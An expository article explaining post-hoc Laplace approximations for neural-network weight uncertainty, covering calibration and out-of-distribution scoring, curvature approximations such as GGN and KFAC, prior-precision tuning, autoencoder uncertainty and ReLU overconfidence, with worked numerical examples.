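# Post-hoc Laplace approximations: adding weight uncertainty to a trained neural network, and where the resulting output uncertainty fails

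## Trained networks, uncertain weights and autoencoders

A post-hoc Laplace approximation adds a measure of uncertainty to a trained neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. The Laplace approximation keeps the trained weights and fits a Gaussian distribution around them, using the curvature of the training loss. Varying the weights within this Gaussian varies the outputs, and users of the method treat a wide spread of outputs as a sign that the network's answer is unreliable.

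How far that reading can be trusted depends on the task. In *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022) applied the method to autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The uncertainty grew with distance from the training data, as one would hope, but it had little visible relation to what the images showed. To judge that result, the reader needs some Bayesian statistics, some ways of scoring an uncertainty estimate, and an understanding of what an autoencoder computes.

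### Two reasons to doubt a prediction

Training produces a single list of weights, θ. For an input x, the network computes one output, f_θ(x), which is the same on every run. A network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces will also return an age for a photograph of a teapot. Classifiers output probabilities, but these also come from the single function f_θ, and training constrains them only on inputs like the training examples.

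There are two reasons to doubt the estimated age. The first is noise in the data, or *aleatoric* uncertainty. Two people can look alike and differ in age by five years, so even a perfect model of faces would make some errors. The second is ignorance about the weights, one form of *epistemic* uncertainty. If the training set held very few photographs of people over ninety, many settings of the weights would fit the data about equally well but give different ages for people that old. More photographs of old people would reduce this uncertainty. More photographs of the same kind would not reduce the noise, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that changing the problem can. With a second measurement of each person, some of what looked like chance becomes predictable.

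So the boundary moves with the choice of inputs and model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the split as a modelling convention. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call it incoherent as commonly used, because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each to mean several different mathematical quantities. For example, the noise a model infers from limited data is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be a poor one. I think the objection is sound, but it is less of a problem for a narrower quantity, the spread in the outputs that comes from a given spread in the weights.

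That quantity has an exact definition once there is a probability distribution over the weights.

### Training as a search for the most probable weights

Bayesian statistics supplies such a distribution. It starts from a *prior*, p(θ), which describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The *likelihood*, p(D | θ), is the probability of the training data D if the weights were θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

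$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the *posterior over weights*. Ordinary training already uses it, though few people who train networks need to think of it that way. Suppose each target y equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and suppose the prior on every weight is a Gaussian centered at zero with variance 1/α. The number α is the *prior precision*: a large α says that the weights are probably small. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so taking the negative logarithm of the posterior gives

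$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert y_n - f_\theta(x_n)\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying through by 2σ² turns the first term into the sum of squared errors on the N training examples and the second into σ²α times the squared length of the weight vector. The second term is *weight decay*, a standard penalty that discourages large weights. Minimizing squared error plus weight decay is therefore the same as maximizing the posterior density, and the weights at the maximum are the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. The same argument applies to classifiers, which usually minimize cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the labels. In practice, an optimizer reaches a good local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

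The MAP estimate gives the location of the posterior's peak but not its width. If the density falls steeply in every direction, the data largely determine the weights, but if it stays nearly flat in some direction, very different weights explain the data almost as well. The single trained network does not show whether this is the case.

### From a spread of weights to a spread of outputs

To predict with the whole posterior, one averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability:

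$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. The usual approach is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as the Gaussian fitted from curvature, then sample several weight settings from it and run the network once with each. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures how much the output changes from one plausible weight setting to another.

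The effect of weight uncertainty on the output depends on the input. Suppose f_θ(x) = θx, where the single weight θ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. At x = 1 the output has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1; at x = 10 it has mean 20 and standard deviation 1. The weight's standard deviation is the same in both cases, but the output's is |x| times as large.

Noise then comes on top. For a single numerical output, the total variance is a sum of two terms, which Gillis and Trappenberg give in the form used for collections of networks:

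$$\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma_\theta^2(x)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta[f_\theta(x)]}_{\text{weights}}$$

The weight term, the variance of f_θ(x) over the posterior, is also an expected increase in squared error. If θ were the true weights, the best prediction would be f_θ(x), and predicting the posterior average instead would add an expected squared error equal to the squared distance between the two. Averaging this squared distance over the posterior gives the variance. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the added error *regret*, so the variance is the regret a Bayesian should expect.

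This calculation assumes, however, that the posterior is correct. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an expected loss of this kind is subjective and doesn't guarantee how well the beliefs behind it match reality. A badly chosen prior or a crude approximation to the posterior still produces a variance, so stated uncertainty needs to be checked against outcomes.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* when its stated uncertainty agrees with its actual error. For classifiers, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Since a real test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, one sorts them into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE,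 is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take an invented test of 100 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
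| Above 2/3 | 50 | 0.94 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.105. If all 100 predictions are put into one bin instead, the average confidence is 0.695, the accuracy is 0.63, and the ECE drops to 0.065, although the predictions are the same. It drops because the classifier was underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, and these errors partly cancel. Reported ECE values therefore mean little unless the binning is reported too.

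Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an old 5-layer network was close to calibrated. Training with less weight decay made calibration worse. Their finding motivated much of the later work, but it describes the networks of 2017. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, more recent architectures are often better calibrated without any correction.

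Calibration needs a different definition for regression, where the output is a number or a set of numbers, because predictions can't be counted as correct or incorrect. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) requires that among all inputs with predicted variance σ², the average squared error be σ². In practice, one again bins the inputs, this time by predicted variance, and compares the root of the mean variance (RMV) in each bin with the root of the mean squared error (RMSE). The paper's summary score, the expected normalized calibration error, averages |RMV − RMSE| / RMV over the bins. If a bin has a mean predicted variance of 0.04 and a mean squared error of 0.09, its RMV is 0.2, its RMSE is 0.3, and it contributes 0.5 to the average.

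Checking each level of variance separately addresses a flaw in an earlier definition of calibration, which required only that, over the whole dataset, a fraction p of the true values fall below the p-th percentile of their predicted distributions. Levi and colleagues constructed a forecaster that passes this test perfectly while drawing the width of each prediction at random, regardless of the input. They acknowledge that their own definition also has a loophole. A model that predicts the same variance for every input, equal to its average squared error, has a calibration error of zero but doesn't help tell good predictions from bad. They recommend reporting how much the predicted uncertainties vary alongside the calibration error.

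Squared error on real targets includes noise, so it should be compared with the total predictive variance. The variance from weight uncertainty alone can be a good estimate of regret and still be much smaller than the squared error.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A less demanding use of uncertainty is to flag *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, those unlike anything in the training data. The size of the variance does not matter as long as unfamiliar inputs get larger values than familiar ones. The standard score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the fraction of OOD inputs flagged against the fraction of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes.

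The area is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input receives a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images have variances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three OOD images have variances 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The OOD image has the higher variance in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100% (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). A value below 50% means that familiar inputs tend to get higher uncertainty than OOD inputs.

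Multiplying every variance by ten ruins calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration. Paplhám and colleagues argue that it is also weak evidence of good epistemic uncertainty. The best possible OOD score is the ratio of an input's probability density under the unfamiliar distribution to its density under the familiar one, which does not depend on the size of the network's errors. They compared fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labelled each image, which let them estimate regret directly. Some methods ranked near the top on one criterion and at the bottom on another.

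### Autoencoders

An autoencoder learns from inputs without labels. Its *encoder* e turns an input x into a short list of numbers, the code z = e(x), and its *decoder* d turns the code back into something of the original size. Training minimizes the *reconstruction error* ‖x − d(e(x))‖². The target is the input itself, so the derivation of the MAP estimate applies with y = x. For their illustrations, Miani and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compressed each image from 28 × 28 = 784 pixels to two numbers. The network cannot copy 784 values into two numbers, so it has to find regularities in how people write digits and use the code to record where a given image falls among them. The space of possible codes is the *latent space*. With two numbers per code, it can be drawn as a map on which similar digits usually lie close together.

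A plain autoencoder reconstructs some images almost perfectly and badly distorts others, but like any other trained network, it doesn't indicate when its outputs are unreliable, either in the code or in the reconstruction. A variational autoencoder, a related design, has a network predict a variance as an extra output. With a distribution over the weights, one can draw many encoder–decoder pairs, pass the same image through all of them, and measure how much the codes and the reconstructions vary.

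*Latent-space uncertainty* is the variance of the codes, which indicates how precisely the data determine the image's position in the latent space. *Output-space uncertainty* is the variance of the reconstructions, with one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. The two can differ. For example, if one draw of the weights rotates every code by a few degrees around the center of the latent space and the decoder's first layer rotates them back, the reconstructions stay the same even though the codes have moved. One can also leave out the encoder, pick points in the latent space, and decode each one with many sampled decoders. Summing the pixel variances at each point gives a heat map over the latent space, but it still shows output-space uncertainty.

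Miani and colleagues fixed the noise variance at 1 for every pixel, which makes the negative log-likelihood equal to half the squared error plus a constant. This value is hardly meant to describe the actual noise in pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. Because the noise variance is the same for every pixel, any pattern in the variance image has to come from uncertainty in the weights.

A hastily written digit could be a 4 or a 9, which differ mostly in the stroke that closes the loop at the top. Ideally, the uncertainty has *semantic structure*, with high variance in the pixels along that stroke and low variance in the stem, which both digits share. Variance spread evenly along every edge of the digit is less informative. It reflects something real, since small shifts in position change edge pixels most, but it would look much the same for a perfectly clear 4. Uniform variance over the whole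 image is less informative still, even if its average level matches the average squared error and rises for OOD inputs.

The variance image doesn't show whether pixels change together. A pixel that is white in half the reconstructions and black in the other half has variance 0.25, whether it changes with its neighbors or independently of them. The same variance image could therefore come from a mix of well-formed 4s and 9s, or from digits covered in speckle. Telling these apart requires looking at the individual reconstructions, as Miani and colleagues did in a test that hid the upper half of each digit. The visible part of a 5 could equally belong to a 3, and that of a 7 to a 9. A network distribution that captures this ambiguity should produce some complete 5s and some complete 3s from the same lower half, rather than a blurred mix of the two.

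## How the Gaussian is fitted, 1990 to 2021

Drawing many encoder–decoder pairs requires a distribution over the network's weights, but the true posterior has no usable formula. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace handled a similar problem by replacing a density with a Gaussian that matches it near its peak. John Denker and Yann LeCun applied this idea to neural networks in 1990, without using Laplace's name. In 1991 and 1992 David MacKay, who usually gets the credit, developed it into a working framework that also covered the choice of prior.

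### Expanding the log posterior

Let E(θ) be the data loss, meaning the negative log-likelihood of the training data. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

$$L(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

A second-order Taylor expansion around some weights θ* approximates this function by its value, slope and curvature at that point:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta-\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top A\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

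Here g is the gradient of L at θ*, and A is its matrix of second derivatives. The penalty (α/2)‖θ‖² has curvature α in every direction, so A equals the Hessian of the data loss plus α times the identity matrix I. If θ* is the MAP estimate, it lies at a minimum of L. The gradient is zero there, and the middle term drops out. Since the posterior density is proportional to exp(−L), what remains is

$$p(\theta\mid D) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top A\,(\theta-\theta^*)\right) \quad\text{(approximately)}$$

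This is the formula of a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance A⁻¹:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\approx\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta^*,\ \bigl(\nabla^2 E(\theta^*)+\alpha I\bigr)^{-1}\right)$$

A is the *precision* matrix (the inverse of the covariance) of the approximate posterior, and it is the sum of a term from the data and a term from the prior. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature λ, the posterior variance is 1/(λ + α). This variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because λ is large, and it equals the prior variance, 1/α, in directions where the loss is flat and λ is zero.

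The formula uses only the curvature at one point, but the real posterior may be lopsided or have many separate peaks. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, stress that the Gaussian shape comes from cutting off the Taylor series at the quadratic term, and that one should judge the approximation by its predictions.

### One weight and two observations

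Take a "network" with a single weight, f(x) = wx, unit noise variance, α = 1, and two training examples (x, y): (1, 1.1) and (2, 1.9). The negative log posterior is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.1-w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.9-2w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

Its derivative is 6w − 4.9, which is zero at the MAP weight, w = 0.817. Without the prior, least squares would give 0.98. The second derivative is 6, with 1 from the example at x = 1, 4 from the example at x = 2, and 1 from the prior. The posterior is therefore a Gaussian with mean 0.817 and variance 1/6, or a standard deviation of 0.41. At x = 3, the predicted mean is 2.45. The weight contributes a variance of 9 × 1/6 = 1.5 and the noise adds 1, for a total of 2.5.

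L is exactly quadratic in this example, so the Laplace approximation makes no error. For calibration, it matters that the targets 1.1 and 1.9 affect the mean of the weight but not its variance. If the second target had been −1.9, a straight line through the origin would have fitted the data badly, but the variance would still have been 1/6. Only a larger estimate of the noise variance would have increased it.

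### When training stops early

People usually stop training a network when its error on held-out data stops improving, before the gradient reaches zero, so the middle term of the expansion doesn't vanish. Completing the square shows that the fitted Gaussian should then have its mean at θ* − A⁻¹g instead of θ*. If training in the one-weight example stopped at w = 0.5, the gradient would be −1.9, and the correction would add 1.9/6 = 0.317, moving the mean to the peak at 0.817. In practice, people usually skip the correction, which would leave the Gaussian centered at 0.5, about three quarters of a standard deviation from the peak. In a real network the curvature varies with the weights, so even the corrected mean would only be an estimate.

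The curvature can also have the wrong sign. For example, suppose a model has two weights in a row, f(x) = uvx, with the single training example (1, 5), unit noise and α = 1. The gradient of L is zero at u = v = 0, but this point is a saddle. Increasing u and v together lowers the loss, and the curvature in that direction is −4, so the formula would give a variance of −1/4, which is impossible. The posterior peaks at u = v = 2 and u = v = −2. Both peaks give the same function, but a Laplace approximation describes only one of them.

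### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with P weights has P² entries. With a million weights, it has a trillion entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Every practical version of the method therefore replaces the Hessian with something smaller or easier to compute.

Nearly all of them start from the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). For training example n, let J_n be the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per weight, and let H_n be the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The chain rule splits the Hessian of the data loss into two sums:

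$$\nabla^2 E = \underbrace{\sum_n J_n^\top H_n J_n}_{\text{GGN}} \;+\; \sum_n\sum_k e_{nk}\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_n)$$

The factor e_nk is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k. For squared error with unit noise, it is the prediction minus the target, and for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability minus the label. The GGN keeps the terms J^⊤HJ and discards the sum that contains second derivatives of the network. H_n is the identity matrix for squared error with unit noise, and diag(p) − pp^⊤ for a classifier with output probabilities p. Neither has negative curvature, so the GGN has none either. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) point out in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that adding a positive α then gives a valid covariance at any weights, whether or not they are a MAP estimate. At the saddle u = v = 0, the Jacobian is (0, 0), the GGN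 is zero, and both weights keep their prior variance of 1. The resulting Gaussian is valid, but the network at its mean weights still predicts 0 for an observation of 5, because replacing the Hessian with the GGN changes only the covariance.

Discarding the second sum changes nothing if every prediction error is zero or if the outputs are linear in the weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, find zero errors a poor justification, since a network that fits noisy data perfectly has overfitted. They rely on linearity instead. On this view, using the GGN means replacing the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights, a model for which the GGN is the exact Hessian.

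At the peak u = v = 2, the prediction is 4 and the error is −1. Including the prior, the exact precision matrix has 5 on its diagonal and 3 off it, while the GGN version has 5 and 4. If u and v increase together, the curvature is 8 under the exact matrix and 9 under the GGN. If u increases and v decreases by the same small amount ε, the output becomes (2 + ε)(2 − ε) = 4 − ε², so it is unchanged to first order. A change of weights that does this for every training output is called a *kernel direction*. The exact Hessian gives this direction a variance of 1/2, while the GGN gives it the full prior variance of 1 because it uses only first derivatives of the output.

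The GGN of a large network has many kernel directions, in which it has no curvature. Each output on each training example adds at most one direction with curvature. Edeling and Coveney trained a small network with 2,701 weights and one output on 50 examples, so the prior alone determines the variance in at least 2,651 dimensions.

The GGN solves the problem of negative curvature, but it is still a P × P matrix, so its size remains a problem. Keeping only the diagonal takes the least computation and leaves P numbers to store and invert, but it discards every correlation between weights. In the two-weight network, an error in u can compensate for an error in v, and a diagonal matrix cannot represent that.

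Kronecker-factored curvature, or KFAC, retains some of the correlations between weights in the same layer. For one layer and one output, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the activation entering the weight times the sensitivity of the output to the value the weight feeds into. With activations a and sensitivities s, one example's contribution to that layer's block of the GGN is a Kronecker product, aa^⊤ ⊗ ss^⊤, which multiplies every entry of one small matrix by every entry of the other. KFAC averages the two small matrices separately over the training set and takes the Kronecker product of the averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a block of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two factors.

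KFAC ignores correlations between layers. Within a layer, it also ignores whether activations and sensitivities tend to be large on the same examples. If two examples have squared activations 1 and 4 and squared sensitivities 4 and 1, the true sum of products is 8, but KFAC multiplies the averages and gives 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5. The size of the factors also grows with the square of a layer's width, so they require a lot of memory and computation when the outputs are images.

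Another option, *last-layer Laplace*, fits the Gaussian only to the final layer's weights and holds the rest of the network fixed. A classifier with 512 features and 10 classes has 5,130 weights and biases in its last layer, and the full matrix for these takes up about 100 megabytes. The outputs are linear in those weights, so the GGN equals the Hessian. The method leaves out uncertainty about the features. This is a severe limitation for an autoencoder, because the encoder stays fixed and the codes have no uncertainty.

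*Subnetwork Laplace* selects some weights from anywhere in the network, keeps the correlations among them, and fixes the others at their trained values. There is some evidence that a few weights account for most of the curvature. In a network of about a million weights that predicts concrete strength, Edeling and Coveney attributed 95% of the curvature in the three leading directions to 0.1% of the weights. In a network that generates molecules, the share was 7.6% of the weights. But the data already determine high-curvature weights well, so much of the uncertainty may lie in the other weights, which weakens the case for subnetworks.

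Low-rank methods keep the few directions with the highest curvature, which can involve any of the weights. They never build the GGN matrix, only multiply it by vectors. To multiply it by a vector v, a program computes J_n v in a forward pass, multiplies the result by H_n, and then multiplies by J_n^⊤ using backpropagation. The Lanczos algorithm uses only these products to find the leading eigenvectors. It multiplies a starting vector by the matrix repeatedly, makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, and solves a small eigenvalue problem in the space they span. Low-rank methods discard the curvature in all other directions but differ in the variance they assign there. The version in Weber and colleagues' software assigns the prior variance 1/α, whereas Edeling and Coveney assign zero variance.

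### Two ways to predict

*Sampled Laplace* is the usual approach of drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the original network with each draw, here S times:

$$\theta_s \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, \Sigma), \qquad \bar f(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_{\theta_s}(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[f(x)] \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl(f_{\theta_s}(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here Σ is the covariance from whichever curvature approximation one has chosen. *Linearized Laplace* replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights:

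$$f^{\text{lin}}_\theta(x) = f_{\theta^*}(x) + J(x)(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad f^{\text{lin}}_\theta(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(x),\ J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\bigr)$$

A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so no sampling is necessary. The mean is the trained network's own prediction, so adding the uncertainty does not reduce accuracy in regression. The input x affects the variance only through the Jacobian J(x), which tends to grow away from the data, so the variance tends to grow there too. In regression, one adds the noise variance σ² to this variance.

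In the two-weight network at x = 1, linearized Laplace gives the following variances.

| Curvature used | What it discards | Output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | Nothing | 1.00 |
| GGN | Second derivatives of the network | 0.89 |
| Diagonal of the GGN, or KFAC | Correlation between u and v | 1.60 |
| Last layer (v only) | Uncertainty in u | 0.80 |
| One leading direction of the GGN | Curvature in other directions | 0.89 |

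Diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature are the same here because each layer has only one weight. Keeping only the leading direction loses nothing at x = 1, because the omitted direction doesn't affect the output to first order.

Sampling weights from the same GGN-based Gaussian gives an average output of 3.56 and a variance of 1.40, compared with 4 and 0.89 for the linearized formula. The results differ because the product uv is not linear in the weights, and the gap can be far wider in large networks. Immer and colleagues argue that, for consistency, predictions should come from the linearized model because the GGN belongs to that model. For last-layer Laplace, the two methods give the same output distribution, apart from sampling error, because the network is already linear in the uncertain weights.

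A classifier must also convert its uncertain outputs into probabilities. With two classes and a single output of mean m and variance v, the *probit approximation* divides m by √(1 + πv/8) before applying the logistic function. An output of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 if it is certain and 0.78 if its variance is 4. Uncertainty moves the probability towards one half without changing which class is more probable.

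### Choosing the prior precision again

Training with weight decay already implies a value of α, but users of the method commonly choose a new one afterwards, because they picked the weight decay to get accurate predictions rather than good uncertainty estimates. Some networks are trained without weight decay, which implies α = 0 and would make the variance along a kernel direction infinite.

The new value of α matters a great deal because the variance along every kernel direction is 1/α. Reducing α from 1 to 0.01 multiplies that variance by 100 but barely changes the variance along a direction with curvature 1,000. Moving the weights along a kernel direction leaves the outputs on the training examples unchanged to first order, but it usually changes the outputs on unfamiliar inputs. There are so many kernel directions that α largely determines how large the uncertainty is on those inputs.

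MacKay's way of choosing it uses only the training data. The *marginal likelihood*, or evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over all weights the prior allows, which is the denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule. The Laplace approximation gives a formula for it, since the integral of a Gaussian is known:

$$\log p(D\mid\alpha) \approx -E(\theta^*) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + \frac{P}{2}\log\alpha - \frac{1}{2}\log\det\bigl(\nabla^2E(\theta^*)+\alpha I\bigr)$$

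A large α makes the trained weights improbable under the prior, through the second term. A small α spreads the prior over many weights that fit the data badly, and the last two terms penalize this. For fixed weights, setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the data loss. MacKay interpreted γ as the number of weight directions that the data determine. A steep direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a flat one adds nothing.

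In the one-weight example, λ is 5 and the weight is 0.817, so the formula gives α = 1.21. But the MAP weight for α = 1.21 is 0.789, and for that weight the formula gives α = 1.28. MacKay's procedure alternates between retraining and resetting α until both values stop changing, which happens here at w = 0.776 and α = 1.32. Retraining a large network several times takes too much computation, so users today set α once and keep the original weights. Their Gaussian is therefore centered on weights that are not the MAP estimate for the α they use.

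In this example the discrepancy is small, but Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, found that it can be serious for networks whose training was stopped early. For a network of 2,600 weights on toy data, the standard formula gave an α that made the error bars wider than the overall spread of the targets. Their remedy uses the linearized model, whose loss is convex, so an optimizer can find its true minimum with little compute. They alternate between finding that minimum and resetting α, and they use the minimum's weights in place of θ* in the term ‖θ*‖². The predicted mean is still the output of the original network.

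Antorán and colleagues also found a problem with normalization layers, which are common and rescale the values passing through a network. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by any positive number leaves the outputs unchanged, but shrinking them always lowers the weight decay penalty, so the loss has no minimum and a MAP estimate doesn't exist. With a single prior precision α for the whole network, the error bars depend on the arbitrary size of those weights. They therefore give each normalized group of weights its own prior precision. If the weights in a group double, their Jacobian entries halve, and dividing the group's prior precision by four keeps the error bars exactly the same.

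The size of modern networks also causes a problem. The number γ cannot exceed the number of training outputs, but ‖θ*‖² grows with the number of weights, so α can become very small and the prior variance very large. Edeling and Coveney encountered this problem and now apply the formula only within the few directions they retain.

The alternative is to try several values of α and keep the one that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. This requires extra data but measures something closer to what users want. Some researchers include OOD data in the search, which makes later success at detecting OOD inputs less surprising. Weber and colleagues compared the options on a small network fitted to a noisy sine wave, scoring each by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. With the full curvature matrix and linearized prediction, tuning α and the noise variance together gave 0.90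 when they used the marginal likelihood and 0.51 when they tuned the likelihood of the predictions directly. When a grid search adjusted α alone, the order reversed, with 0.85 for the marginal likelihood and 1.44 for direct tuning. With sampled prediction, the same four combinations scored between 2.1 and 4.4. One toy problem can't settle which tuning method is better, but it does show that readers can learn little about the quality of a result from the name of the curvature approximation alone.

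### The recipe in software

By 2020 most of these pieces existed, but in separate implementations. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) combined them in a PyTorch library. The user wraps a trained model, passes the training data through it once to compute the curvature, chooses α, and requests predictions. By default, the library uses last-layer Laplace with a Kronecker-factored GGN, selects α using the marginal likelihood, and computes predictions in closed form, with the probit approximation for classifiers.

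These defaults came from a comparison of many combinations on image classifiers. KFAC clearly outperformed diagonal curvature. Fitting only the last layer after training usually worked better than fitting all weights, because it suffered less from *underfitting*, which means giving much probability to weights that fit the training data badly. The method also ran almost as fast as the plain network, while ensembles and other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long to train and run.

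The library's default made classifiers less overconfident on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but little or no better at distinguishing them from familiar ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the default lowered average confidence on OOD images from 76.1% to 69.0%, while the AUROC for detecting them rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%. An ensemble of separately trained networks reached an AUROC of 94.0%. On MNIST, the default also lowered confidence, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 96.5% to 96.2%. Last-layer versions have nonetheless remained the usual choice, and in 2026 Gillis and Trappenberg described them as the most practical form of the method.

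In 2025, Weber and colleagues released laplax, which implements the same method in JAX, another framework. It handles curvature entirely through matrix–vector products and supports full, diagonal and low-rank approximations. At its release it had no general version of KFAC. The curvature of the data loss at fixed weights doesn't depend on α, so laplax computes it once and returns a function that converts any α into a posterior. Trying many values then takes little computation.

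Edeling and Coveney's 2026 method departs further from the textbook derivation. It finds the leading directions of the GGN with the Lanczos algorithm, varies the weights only along these, and runs the original network with each sampled set of weights. Its standard scaling sums the loss over all N training examples, as Bayes' rule requires. It can instead average the loss, which amounts to counting the whole dataset as a single observation. In the one-weight example, averaging reduces the data's contribution to the precision from 5 to 2.5 and raises the weight's variance from 0.17 to 0.29. With ten copies of each example, the standard variance would shrink to 0.02, while the averaged one would stay at 0.29.

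Edeling and Coveney added directions until their 90% intervals covered 90% of held-out observations. On a noisy curve with 50 training examples, this took two directions with the averaged loss and 31 with the standard loss. On the concrete data, it took three directions with the averaged loss, while the standard loss reached only about 60% coverage with 50 directions. They conclude that averaging gives more useful intervals. However, the test favors averaging because the intervals include only weight uncertainty, while the held-out observations also contain noise. A correct posterior narrows as data accumulate, so its intervals for the noiseless curve should miss many noisy observations. Adding the noise variance to the standard intervals would have made the comparison fairer.

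The Gaussian is centered at the pretrained weights, whatever training procedure produced them. Edeling and Coveney describe this as a common approximation, which is exact only if the original weight decay matches the α and the scaling chosen later. In the one-weight example with the averaged loss, the posterior's peak would be at 0.70, but the method would keep the center at 0.817. The harm from moving away from the pretrained weights also depends on the Gaussian's width. Of 10,000 molecules from the pretrained generator, 8,692 were chemically valid. When three directions varied, that number was almost unchanged at 8,732 with the standard scaling but fell to 4,435 with the wider Gaussian from the averaged loss.

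## Why uncertainty grows far from the data, 2020 to 2021

MacKay observed in 1992 that a Bayesian network's uncertainty is naturally high in regions without training data. The first proofs that it must be high came in 2020, in response to a theorem about how badly the same networks behave without weight uncertainty.

### Confidence without weight uncertainty

The theorem concerns networks built from linear layers and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

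Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, the network's confidence in some class at δx tends to 1 as the number δ grows. The points δx form a ray from the origin. The network's linear regions are convex, so the ray can't return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. There, each class's output changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate increases its lead over the others without limit. If two classes have outputs 2δ and δ, the probability of the first is 0.73 at δ = 1 and 0.99995 at δ = 10. The proof requires that no two classes have the same slopes in a region, which is a mild condition for a trained network.

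Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all outputs by one constant chosen on held-out data. The model still becomes overconfident, but farther from the data. In this example, dividing by 5 means that confidence reaches 0.99995 at δ = 50 instead of δ = 10.

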